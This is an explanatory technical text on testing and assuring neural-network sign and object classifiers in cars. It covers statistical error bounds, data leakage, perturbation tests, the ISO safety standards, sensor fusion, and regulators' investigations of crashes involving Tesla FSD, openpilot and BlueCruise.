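With a spread of 1, two classes whose means are 2 apart have a distance of 0.5, and two whose means are 6 apart have a distance of 4.5. If 4.5 is the largest distance, the first pair has a vulnerability of 0.89 and the second has a vulnerability of 0. The quarter of pairs with the highest vulnerability are classed as highly vulnerable, the quarter with the lowest as having low vulnerability, and the rest as moderately vulnerable.

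The three researchers tried this on 10,000 images of German signs. The network misclassified 388 of them. Of these mistakes, 284 (73%) involved pairs in the highly vulnerable quarter, and only one involved a pair in the lowest quarter. When the researchers changed the contrast or brightness, blurred the images or added noise, the number of mistakes rose to between 415 and 788, but the highly vulnerable pairs still accounted for 72% to 76% of them.

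The same pairs were also the hardest to protect. The researchers added classifiers that checked a sign's shape, its colours and then its exact class, and withheld the label if their results didn't match the main network's. This caught 94% of the moderately vulnerable mistakes and 79% of the highly vulnerable ones. The error rate among the remaining labels fell from 3.88% to 0.69%, but the system withheld labels for 561 images (5.61%). By subtraction, it withheld a correct label for about 238 of those images.

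The rating needs no test images, so a developer can use it to decide which ones to collect. However, it only rates pairs relative to each other, so a network that made a tenth as many mistakes would still have a quarter of its pairs in the top group. It also gives mistaking 60 for 80 the same value as mistaking 80 for 60, which can be wrong, as the matrix above shows, and it ignores signs outside the class list.

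A vulnerability rating also doesn't measure harm. In *On Safety Assurance Case for Deep Learning Based Image Classification*, the same researchers combine it with a severity rating and require more convincing evidence for confusions with a higher combined risk. In that paper, they judge similarity by features people can see, such as a sign's shape and colours. For example, a developer could rate both vulnerability and severity from 1 to 3 and multiply the ratings.

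| Confusion | Vulnerability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 read as 80 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 80 read as 60 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Stop read as priority road | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| One warning sign read as another | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The developer would then collect the most test signs for the first row. The developer should still test dangerous confusions with a low product, because a network may respond to features that people do not notice.

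### How test data leak into training

If a developer films 1,000 signs in 30 frames each, shuffles all the frames and sets aside 20% for testing, each test frame has on average 23 near-copies in the training set (80% of the 29 other frames of the same sign). The chance that a test frame has none is practically zero.

Suppose the network misreads 0.2% of frames of familiar signs and 2% of frames of new ones. A test using only familiar signs would give an error rate of 0.2%. If a car then passed 60,000 new signs a year and classified each from a single frame, the developer would expect 120 mistakes a year, but the car would make 1,200.

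Developers can avoid this problem by putting all frames of a sign into the same set. Splitting by street or region is even safer, because a test car that passes the same sign on another day produces a new series of similar frames. Blurred or brightened copies must go in the same set as their originals.

In their study of image perturbations, Lambertenghi and colleagues randomly assigned 90% of the frames from three computer-generated street scenes to training and 10% to validation. The validation score therefore probably overstates how well the network would do on a new street. But they measured their published results on a separate scene, which avoids this problem.

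Leakage can also happen without any shared images. Suppose a developer tests 20 networks on the same 3,000 signs, and each has a true error rate of 1%, or 30 expected mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, the network with the fewest will make only about 20 by chance. A developer who picks that network and reports an error rate of 0.7% understates the true rate. Testing the chosen network on a fresh set of signs, kept aside until the choice is final, would correct this.

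### How many signs are enough?

Even a clean test without a single error does not prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of reading n independent signs correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

If a network reads 3,000 different signs without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3 / 3,000, or 0.1% per sign. The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is about 2.996. A car that passes 60,000 signs a year could still misread up to 60 of them.

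Suppose the developer has filmed each of the 3,000 signs in 30 frames. Counting all 90,000 frames gives an upper bound of about 0.003%, or two mistakes a year. This would be right only if the frames were independent, but they show the same sign with the same dirt in much the same light. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size,

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of frames, m the number per sign and ρ the correlation between mistakes in frames of the same sign.

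| Correlation ρ | Effective number of frames | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90,000 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 23,077 | 0.013% |
| 0.5 | 5,806 | 0.052% |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

A test without errors gives no information about ρ, so the safe choice is to count signs.

Different signs may not be independent either. If most mistakes depend on the weather and all 3,000 signs come from 60 drives, the test resembles 60 trials more than 3,000, and the bound is closer to 5%.

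The number of signs needed rises quickly as the target gets stricter.

| Mistakes a year to rule out | Error rate per sign | Signs needed, no error found | Signs needed, one error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1% | 300 | 470 |
| 60 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 6 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 |

These numbers apply to each slice the developer wants to make a claim about. Testing 43 classes by day and by night, in dry and wet weather, gives 172 slices. Showing an error rate below 1% in each takes 51,600 signs, all read correctly. Even then, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so as many as nine of the 172 could be wrong. To be 95% sure that all the bounds hold together, the developer needs about 814 signs per slice, or 140,000 in total. It makes sense to focus this effort on the slices with the highest risk rather than on every combination.

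The same rule applies to distance. To show that false emergency braking occurs less than once in 100,000 kilometres, test cars have to cover 300,000 kilometres without an incident. A new software version needs new evidence, but the developer can replay recorded camera data through it. Replaying the data tests the classifier's labels, but it cannot show how the traffic would have reacted if the car had braked.

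### What altered images can reveal

Recordings contain little fog or glare, so developers also alter images. Lambertenghi and colleagues searched 2,943 papers for methods of doing this and catalogued 38 in eight categories, including noise, blur, weather, distortion and colour changes.

Researchers tested 32 image alterations. They left out alterations such as strong rotations, after which even a person could not steer correctly. They also dropped zoom blur because it took 95.6 milliseconds per frame, and a simulator running at 30 frames a second allows only 33.3. To set the strength levels, they increased each alteration until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum, and divided the range into five steps.

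The two systems tested were SegFormer, a transformer used for segmentation, and DAVE-2, a small convolutional network used for driving. Neither is a sign classifier. DAVE-2 was trained separately for two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Each alteration was tested on ten roads at five strengths, for a total of 50 runs per alteration in each simulator.

| Alteration | Segmentation score (0.66 on unaltered images) | Runs completed, Udacity | Runs completed, Donkey Car |
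|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Scattered bright and dark pixels | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Swapped or inverted colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Shifted image | not tested | 20% | 64% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |

Noise badly damaged the segmentation but hardly affected the driving, while artificial snow did the reverse in one simulator. Mirzarazi and colleagues list white noise on sensor data as a test method. A developer who tested the Udacity network only with white noise would have seen 7 failures in 50 runs and missed the 35 that snow caused. The results also differ so much between simulators that a list of dangerous alterations for one system is a poor guide to another.

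In the paper's results, the zigzag lines caused no failures in 100 runs and left the segmentation score unchanged, which contradicts the claim in its introduction that every alteration exposed failures.

Retraining on altered images helped the driving network in snow and darkness as well as in fog and rain. The largest credible gain was in the two night scenes, where the share of roads completed rose from 21% to 78%. The results table lists a larger gain under a dark, overcast sky, from 5% to 85%, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%, because the table lists only 7 failures before retraining and its other rows imply that there were 14 roads.

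Altered images show where a network is weak but not how often a car meets those conditions. A developer can add that information by weighting each error rate by its share of driving. Suppose a recogniser misreads 0.1% of signs in clear weather, 1% in rain and 10% in fog, and these make up 90%, 8% and 2% of the signs. The overall rate is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.08 × 1% + 0.02 × 10% = 0.37%

or 222 mistakes in 60,000 signs. Fog accounts for more than half of them. The result is only as good as the artificial fog, so the developer has to check at least a sample of real fog images.

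### Scenarios, noise and proofs

Perturbation tests on single images also leave out the rest of the car. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several studies in which such tests failed to reveal problems that appeared when the network drove. Scenario tests include the rest of the system. For example, a pedestrian dummy steps out from behind a parked car, and testers check whether the approaching car stops. But the developer has to choose which scenarios to test, because ten properties, such as the speeds, the light and the pedestrian's position, give nearly ten million combinations if each has five possible values.

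Formal verification replaces samples with a mathematical proof. The usual claim is that a given image keeps its label whatever happens to its pixels, provided that none changes by more than ε grey levels. If the network is linear near this image, the gap between the two highest raw numbers can shrink by at most

ε × Σ |w_i|

where w_i is the effect of pixel i on the gap. Suppose the gap is 3 and the absolute effects add up to 1.2. A change of 2 grey levels can reduce the gap by 2.4, so the label is certain to stay the same. A change of 3 could reduce it by 3.6, so the label may change.

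Real networks are harder to verify because each ReLU neuron can be active or inactive. If 30 neurons can each be in either state, there are about a billion combinations. Verification software therefore often calculates cautious bounds instead of checking every combination, so it may fail to prove a true claim.

| Method | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario test | Whether the whole car reacts safely in a chosen situation | Situations nobody chose; how often each occurs |
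| Injected noise | How much disturbance a network tolerates | Whether real disturbances look like this; their frequency |
| Formal verification | That no change within a defined range alters a label | Whether the label was right; larger changes; other images |

Formal verification is most useful for small networks and narrow claims, such as resistance to slight sensor noise. The proof has to cover the 8-bit network that runs in the car, since a proof for the 32-bit original may not hold for it. Formal verification cannot replace tests on real signs, because no formula describes all the ways fog and dirt can make a 60 look like an 80.

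Unit tests, another method on the Brunel list, have a related problem. An engineer can check that a layer multiplies correctly, but nobody has specified what each layer in the middle of the network should recognise.

### What the standards require

The international specification that deals most directly with these questions is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), published three months after the Brunel paper. It covers safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It adapts and extends the older standards ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers weaknesses in systems that work as designed.

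| Design stage | ISO 26262 | ISO 21448 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety goals | Hazard analysis and an integrity level for each hazard | Hazards that arise without a fault; criteria for acceptable risk | Safety requirements for the AI system (clause 9) |
| Architecture | Software structure and protective mechanisms | Changes to a function that triggering conditions make unsafe | Choice of AI technology and protective measures (clause 10) |
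| Data and training | Nothing specific to training data | Guidance on machine learning in an annex | Safety analysis, design, checking and upkeep of data sets (clause 11) |
| Implementation | Coding rules and confidence in software tools | Little of its own | Confidence in AI frameworks and tools (clause 15) |
| Testing | Tests against the requirements, from software unit to vehicle | Tests of known scenarios and a search for unknown ones | Tests and safety analysis of the AI system (clauses 12 and 13) |
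| Use on the road | Monitoring for faults | Monitoring for new risks | Field data, renewed assessment, retraining and re-approval (clause 14) |

None of the three sets a maximum misclassification rate. ISO explains in the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 that applications differ too widely and the technology changes too fast for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. For each project, developers instead have to build an assurance argument that links a safety claim to evidence.

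A developer might claim that a sign recogniser misreads fewer than 0.1% of 60 km/h signs as 80 km/h. The developer would support this claim with a test on 3,000 such signs, proof that none of them appeared in training, results for night and rain, and a plan for monitoring cars after release. An assessor can then challenge each part, for example by asking whether all the signs came from the same region.

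### Checking the Brunel clause table

Mirzarazi and colleagues end their paper with a table that assigns each of their remedies to a clause in a standard. They took the clause numbers for ISO/PAS 8800 from a 2023 draft, and the final version has a different structure.

| Remedy in the Brunel paper | Clause cited from the draft | Closest place in the published version |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of network and activation function | 7.4.1–7.4.10 | Clause 10 |
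| Plausibility checks and degradation | 12.5 | 14.6 |
| Redundancy and sensor fusion | 7.6.1 | 10.5 and Annex G |
| Safety analysis | 10.4 | 13.4 |
| Comprehensive review | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 7.6.4 | 10.5 and Annex G |
| Data set safety analysis | 8.4.3 | 11.4.3 |
| Adversarial attack testing | 7.6.4.2 | 12.5.3 |
| Counting correct and wrong answers | 9.5.5.1 | 12.5.6 and Annex H |

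Four entries (12.5, 10.4, 11.5 and 8.4.3) have a clear successor with nearly the same title. The other matches are based on subject matter and are less certain. None of the nine numbers leads to the intended heading in the published version, and some are misleading. For example, clause 12.5 now covers verification and validation rather than measures during operation, and 11.5 only lists the documents that the work on data should produce.

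One match was doubtful even in the draft, because the paper assigns a comprehensive design review to the clause on structuring assurance arguments, and reviewing a design is different from arguing that a system is safe. The table is still useful as a list of topics, but a developer should not copy its numbers into a safety plan.

### Do the older standards suit neural networks?

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are difficult to apply to machine learning because nobody can specify in advance which pixel patterns represent a 60 km/h sign. Mirzarazi and colleagues call the standards inadequate for a different reason, that they were designed for deterministic systems. But a trained network with fixed weights is normally deterministic, since the same pixels produce the same label every time.

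Si and colleagues object that ISO 26262 follows the V-model, in which engineers divide a function into parts, specify each part and test it against its specification. A network learns its function as a whole from examples, so its parts have no such specifications. They also consider ISO 21448 insufficient for highly automated driving because it focuses on driver assistance, where a person can take over. That focus is an argument for using ISO 21448 for driver-assistance systems.

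Of the two older standards, ISO 26262 largely does not address the malfunctions and development steps specific to machine learning. ISO 21448 does deal with the subject, in an annex that ISO/PAS 8800 builds on, although the certification company UL says that neither standard addresses it.

There is also a good case for adapting the older standards instead of replacing them. The safety concerns that Abrecht and colleagues describe fit into the chain of causes in ISO 21448. Mirzarazi and colleagues themselves summarise a survey by Schwalbe and Schels, who argue that developers can apply the software part of ISO 26262 to machine learning if they focus on requirements, development and testing. ISO takes the same approach in ISO/PAS 8800 and considers ISO 26262 sufficient on its own for some AI technologies.

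The older standards give developers of a sign recogniser a sound procedure for finding hazards and controlling ordinary software faults, but much less help with judging whether the training data are adequate. ISO/PAS 8800 fills part of this gap, although ISO notes that it does not cover specific methods such as deep neural networks in detail.

### A hazard analysis that assumes no attentive driver

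*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 to five weaknesses of neural networks: poor generalisation, high computing needs, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. The paper combines this with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity in cars, because the same weakness can cause an accident or help an attacker. The threat analysis rates the risks from poor generalisation and lack of robustness as high and most of the others as medium.

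Their analysis assumes a car at Level 3 or higher, which drives itself at least part of the time. This assumption affects the safety rating because ISO 26262 rates each hazard by severity (S1 to S3), exposure (E1 to E4) and controllability (C1 to C3, where C3 is the hardest to control). The three numbers are added to find the automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL. A sum of 10 gives the strictest level, D, while 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

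If a hazard has severity 3 and exposure 3, its safety integrity level depends on controllability. When nobody can intervene (C3), the three ratings sum to 9 and the level is C. The level falls to B if an attentive driver can usually prevent the accident (C2), and to A if nearly every driver can (C1). Pavlitska and colleagues rate lack of robustness C3 because a car at automation Level 4 or above cannot fall back on a driver. In a Level 2 car the driver has to supervise, so the developer must assess controllability again. The rating may still be C3 for an emergency stop that leaves the driver of the car behind no time to react.

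The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are based on their own judgement, not accident data. They also extend ISO 26262 beyond faults, since a network that misses an unfamiliar object may be working as designed. The analysis is useful for deciding what to test first, but an ASIL derived this way does not give a permitted number of misread signs.

### Type approval

The ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. But in Europe and many countries elsewhere, a new car model needs type approval, and an authority checks it against binding rules. UN Regulation No. 152 covers emergency braking in cars and vans, No. 79 covers steering functions such as lane keeping, and No. 171 covers Level 2 systems. In the EU, Regulation 2019/2144 has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024, and Delegated Regulation 2021/1958 contains the technical rules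 for it.

Speed assistance systems may take the speed limit from a camera, a map or both. A system can therefore display the right limit even when its camera has misread the sign, so approval of the system does not establish the classifier's error rate.

If a car stops for a dummy in all 30 runs of a track test of emergency braking, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still about 10%, and that bound applies only to the dummy, track and weather tested. To show that failures are much rarer on ordinary roads, the carmaker needs far larger tests of its own.

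## What stops a wrong label from causing a crash, and when has that failed?

Even a classifier that has passed large tests will mislabel some objects. Other parts of the car can catch the mistake by comparing the label with later frames, a map or a second sensor, and the driver can brake. These safeguards work poorly when the cause of the mistake, such as fog or low sun, also affects them.

### How much is a second check worth?

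Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1% of stopped vehicles, and the car brakes if either of them reports one. The car then fails only when both miss the same vehicle. With miss rates a and b and a correlation ρ between the misses, the chance of this is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

| Correlation ρ | Missed by both, out of 20,000 stopped vehicles |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22 |
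| 0.5 | 101 |
| 1 (always together) | 200 |

Either sensor alone would miss 200. A correlation of only 0.1 makes the pair miss eleven times as often as independent sensors would, so multiplying two miss rates can badly overstate a system's safety.

The rule for combining the sensors also matters. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a vehicle, it also brakes for every false alarm from either one. Requiring both sensors to agree removes most false alarms, but the car then fails to brake for any vehicle that either sensor misses. If the sensors' errors were independent, this rule would make the car miss 398 of the 20,000 vehicles, about twice as many as with one sensor.

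### Later frames and plausibility checks

Combining frames requires fewer resources than any other safeguard. Mishra and colleagues gained 10.6 points in sign recognition by combining up to five classifications. The method fails when the network misclassifies a sign throughout the car's approach.

A plausibility check compares the label with other information the car has. One check estimates an object's real height from its distance and its height in pixels. With the 60-degree camera from the earlier examples, a "pedestrian" 100 pixels tall at a distance of 50 metres would be 3 metres tall, so it is more likely to be a figure on a poster. This check cannot catch a 60 sign misread as 80, because the two signs are the same size.

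A map can help with speed limits, but only if the software allows for the map's own errors. Suppose the camera misreads 1% of signs and the map is out of date for 5% of them. When the two disagree, the camera is at fault in only about 16% of cases:

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.16

Software that always trusted the map would therefore replace about five correct readings for every wrong one it replaced. It would do the most harm at roadworks, where the map is most likely to be out of date.

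Some checks, such as the shape and colour classifiers of Agarwal and colleagues and the small checker network in DeepDyve, use the same image as the main network. They can catch many mistakes, but a dirty windscreen spoils the image for both the check and the main network.

### What radar adds

Fog and darkness hardly affect radar, which sends out radio waves and measures their echo. The echo's delay gives the distance to an object, and its change in frequency gives the object's speed towards or away from the car. However, radar produces a coarse picture and can't read a speed limit or tell a red light from a green one.

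Suppose the camera's estimate of the distance to a vehicle is typically off by 1 metre in clear air and 10 metres in fog, while the radar is off by 2 metres in both. If the errors c and r are independent, the best weighted average of the two estimates has an error of

1 / √(1/c² + 1/r²)

which is 0.9 metres in clear air and 2.0 metres in fog.

| Weights for camera and radar | Error in clear air | Error in fog |
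|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 1.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Equal weights | 1.1 m | 5.1 m |
| Best weights for clear air (80% and 20%) | 0.9 m | 8.0 m |
| Best weights for each condition | 0.9 m | 2.0 m |

Most of the benefit in fog depends on the software noticing the fog and relying less on the camera.

The example also helps explain why a carmaker might give up radar. Tesla stopped using it in 2021, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk's reason, that vision had become so good that radar "actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. In the example, adding radar with equal weights halves the error in fog but makes the clear-air estimate slightly worse, so a company that tested mostly in good weather would see radar as a drawback.

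In *CenterFusion*, Nabati and Qi (2021) added radar to a camera-based object detector and tested it on the nuScenes driving data. The average error in an object's speed fell from 1.63 to 0.61 metres per second on the test set. The detection score, mAP, changed little, falling from 33.8 to 32.6 on the test set and rising from 30.6 to 33.2 on the validation set. In this system, radar was far more useful for measuring how objects moved than for finding and classifying them. The scores are averages over all conditions, so they don't show how much radar helped in the dark or in rain.

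Radar has particular trouble with stopped vehicles. From a moving car, a stopped lorry approaches at the same speed as a bridge or a drain cover, and a low-resolution radar can't always distinguish which of them is in the lane. A developer who wants to avoid emergency stops under bridges can make the software ignore stationary echoes unless the camera confirms a vehicle. The car then brakes for a stopped vehicle only if both sensors detect it, so it won't brake for one that the camera misses.

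### Detecting unfamiliar objects

A second sensor doesn't help when the object is a sign that the network has no class for. The software needs a way to detect that none of its labels fits. Softmax hides a poor fit to every label. In the earlier example of a three-class sign recogniser, the raw numbers 4, 1 and 0 give the same scores as −6, −9 and −10.

One remedy is to calculate a separate score from the raw numbers before softmax discards their overall level:

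familiarity = ln( Σ exp(z) )

This gives 4.1 for the first sign and −5.9 for the second, so a threshold of 0 would accept the first and flag the second. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the method in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* on a network trained to recognise ten classes of small photographs. They set the threshold so the network accepted 95% of familiar images, then showed it images from six unrelated collections. The network accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images using the top softmax score and 33% using the new score.

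Applied to a car that passes 60,000 signs a year, 300 of them outside its class list, these rates would mean the following.

| Method | Unlisted signs flagged | Listed signs flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Top softmax score | 147 | 2,985 |
| Familiarity score | 201 | 2,985 |

About 94% of the better method's flags would be false. The real result could be worse, because a new traffic sign resembles the listed signs more closely than a photograph from an unrelated collection resembles the training photographs. The network may therefore produce high raw numbers for a new sign and never flag it.

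Flagging an object as uncertain also helps only if the car can then do something safe. A speed display can stay blank when the class is uncertain, but emergency braking can't simply ignore the object, so it needs a rule that treats anything solid in the lane as an obstacle. That rule depends on measuring the object's distance and size rather than classifying it.

### When the camera is blinded

A driver-assistance system can use an additional classifier to detect fog and glare by labeling the camera's view as clear or degraded. This classifier's mistakes can be as serious as the main network's. If it misses fog, the car keeps using unreliable labels, and if it warns too often, drivers stop taking the warnings seriously.

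When Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, it introduced a system to detect degraded visibility. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and controls speed on most roads but requires constant supervision, which makes it a Level 2 system. In October 2024, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into FSD crashes in poor visibility.

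NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, including one in November 2023 that killed a person. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and added six recent incidents for review.

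A late warning is of little use to the driver. At 100 km/h, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 42 metres before braking, and braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 55. The warning therefore has to come when the car is about 97 metres, or 3.5 seconds, from a stopped vehicle. If it comes one second before impact, the car hits the vehicle at full speed. A driver who first has to look up from a phone travels another 28 metres for each second that takes.

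Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the regulator. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla also said that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the effect of glare. If this means giving the network raw sensor readings, the small gains that Li, Jin and colleagues measured with raw images offer only modest support for the claim. A pixel that has reached the sensor's maximum contains no detail in either raw or processed images. However, their tests did not examine driving into low sun, so they can't settle whether Tesla's claim is right.

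NHTSA requested much more detail in a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for the size of the training, validation and test sets for two versions of the visibility classifier, and the number of examples with fog, glare or dust in each. It also requested the classification thresholds and the counts of correct warnings, false warnings and misses, which together make up a confusion matrix. Finally, it asked about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which investigators consider relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras.

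Two of the requests concern the tradeoff between misses and false alarms. The agency asks how Tesla reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether this caused more misses. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers are also more likely to overlook a valid warning.

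The evidence points mainly to the architecture, which relies on cameras and on software that detects when they can't see. The training data for that software and its warning threshold may also have contributed. But the published files do not show whether the main network mislabelled a visible vehicle or received an image with no visible vehicle. They also don't show whether an attentive driver could have avoided each crash, and an engineering analysis does not in itself establish a defect. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters when the investigation was upgraded.

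Nine crashes in 3.2 million vehicles do not give an error rate either, because many of these cars may seldom use FSD. In its letter, the agency therefore asks for the number of active subscriptions and the distance driven in each mode. Tesla also told the agency that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which investigators believe may have led to under-reporting.

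In 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into Teslas that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road with FSD engaged. It had by then counted 58 incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths. Some of the cars that ran red lights may have misread them, but a car can also recognise a red light correctly and then apply it to the wrong lane or proceed anyway.

### Stopped vehicles and openpilot

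NHTSA's newest case concerns comma.ai's devices, which car owners install themselves. The devices run openpilot, open-source software that controls lane centering and adaptive cruise control. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 30,000 devices on 21 September 2026, after five crashes in which cars with these devices hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Three people died and 11 others were injured.

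The agency suspects that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". Detecting and responding are separate steps, and a failure in either could cause the same crash. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* describes the system as powered on or engaged in all five crashes, but Lambert reports only that the agency had confirmed this for "multiple crashes".

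One of the fatal crashes happened in Louisiana in February 2026. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) reports that a Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, killing two passengers in the back of the Toyota. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers. If those developers changed how the software chooses its speed or when it brakes, it might have failed to stop even if the original network recognised the police car.

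Limits on braking could also explain some of the crashes. Comma.ai warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect its cruise control and that the system has built-in limits on hard braking. Such a limit would matter if, for example, a car at 110 km/h detected a stopped vehicle 100 metres ahead and started braking at once.

| Maximum braking | Distance needed to stop | Result |
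|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² (hard braking) | 58 m | Stops in time |
| 3.5 m/s² (an assumed limit) | 133 m | Hits the vehicle at 55 km/h |

With the lower braking limit, even a correct label at 100 metres would not prevent the crash. The network would have to recognise the vehicle from more than 133 metres away, where a car 1.8 metres wide is about 22 pixels wide in the 60-degree camera's image. The braking limit therefore determines what resolution the classifier needs.

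Since all five crashes involved slow or stopped vehicles, the most likely weakness is in how the system detects such vehicles or how it is designed to respond to them. Comma.ai's warning suggests that the company knew of this limitation. Under ISO 21448, the limitation would be a functional insufficiency, and a stopped vehicle would be the triggering condition. Openpilot's public source code makes it easier to examine than most systems, but the code does not show which version ran in each car or what the driver was doing. According to Infobae, Comma.ai did not respond to requests for comment. The company requires drivers to be ready to take over at all times and uses a camera to monitor them.

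Five crashes among 30,000 openpilot devices is about 60 times the rate of nine among 3.2 million Teslas, but that doesn't show that openpilot is 60 times as dangerous. The two investigations cover different kinds of crash, and neither count accounts for how far the cars drove with the system engaged.

### The driver as the last safeguard

Drivers can catch mistakes of every kind, but a reliable system gives them less reason to pay attention. Suppose a system fails to brake for a stopped vehicle once in 10,000 hours, and its driver is inattentive 5% of the time. If the two are independent, a failure coincides with inattention once in 200,000 hours. A system that fails once in 50,000 hours would be five times as safe if drivers stayed as attentive. If they respond to the better system by being inattentive 25% of the time, a failure still coincides with inattention once in 200,000 hours.

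Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show how this safeguard can fail. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes both as collisions with stationary vehicles at highway speed. In San Antonio, at 9:48 p.m., the Ford hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia, according to the NTSB, the other Ford hit two stationary vehicles in the left lane.

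The NTSB concluded that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes. The driver-monitoring system missed glances away from the road. It also failed to distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Driver monitoring is a classification task, and both failures are false negatives. A camera-based system that measures only gaze direction would give a phone and the road behind it the same label, however many frames it combined.

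BlueCruise uses radar as well as a camera, so a second sensor was not enough to prevent these crashes. Earlier in its investigation of the system, NHTSA found that it could falsely detect stationary objects at longer distances, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tesla faces federal investigation into self-driving feature*. Developers commonly deal with such false alarms by making the software brake less readily for stationary objects, which makes it more likely to miss real ones. The evidence here points to detection and the braking rules as well as driver monitoring, but not to any particular choice in training the network.

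Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash when investigators called a month later. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* explains that Ford's system for collecting data from its cars was not designed to transmit crash data. A carmaker that can overlook a fatal crash will probably overlook many near misses too, although these could provide some of the most useful images for retraining.

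Claims about a crash also need checking against the car's data. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes a crash in California in October 2026 in which a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active. The crash can be evidence about the classifier only if FSD was active, in which case both the detection of the closure and the monitoring of the driver would need explaining.

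### Tests of production cars

Controlled tests avoid some of these uncertainties because the testers know what the car faced and whether the system was on. In 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, tested automatic emergency braking in three cars from 2023. Each car drove at 25 mph (40 km/h) in the dark towards an adult dummy crossing the road. The testers varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothes, which included a reflective jacket and reflective strips like those road workers wear.

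| Car | Result across all test runs |
|---|---|
| Mazda CX-5 | Hit the dummy in 88% |
| Honda CR-V | Hit the dummy in 84% |
| Subaru Forester | Avoided the dummy in all but one |

The institute warned that clothing which makes pedestrians easier for drivers to see can make them invisible to crash prevention systems. Several design stages could be responsible. The training images may have contained few people in reflective strips, or the strips may have overexposed parts of the image and hidden the outline of the body. The network may also have mistaken the bright, separate strips for road markings or signs. Carmakers rarely publish their network designs or training data, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

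The test does show that the problem is avoidable. It also complicates the case for a second type of sensor, because the Subaru uses two cameras, while the Honda and the Mazda each combine one camera with radar. Two cameras can measure distance by comparing their views, which may help to detect a solid object even when its appearance is unfamiliar. But the test included only one model from each maker, so it can't separate the effect of the sensors from that of the software.

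Passing a standard test does not show that a car's other functions are safe, or that the tested function works in other conditions. The Next Web (2026) reports that the 2026 Tesla Model Y passed eight of NHTSA's driver-assistance evaluations, including one of emergency braking for pedestrians. Those evaluations do not cover FSD, which NHTSA was investigating at the time.

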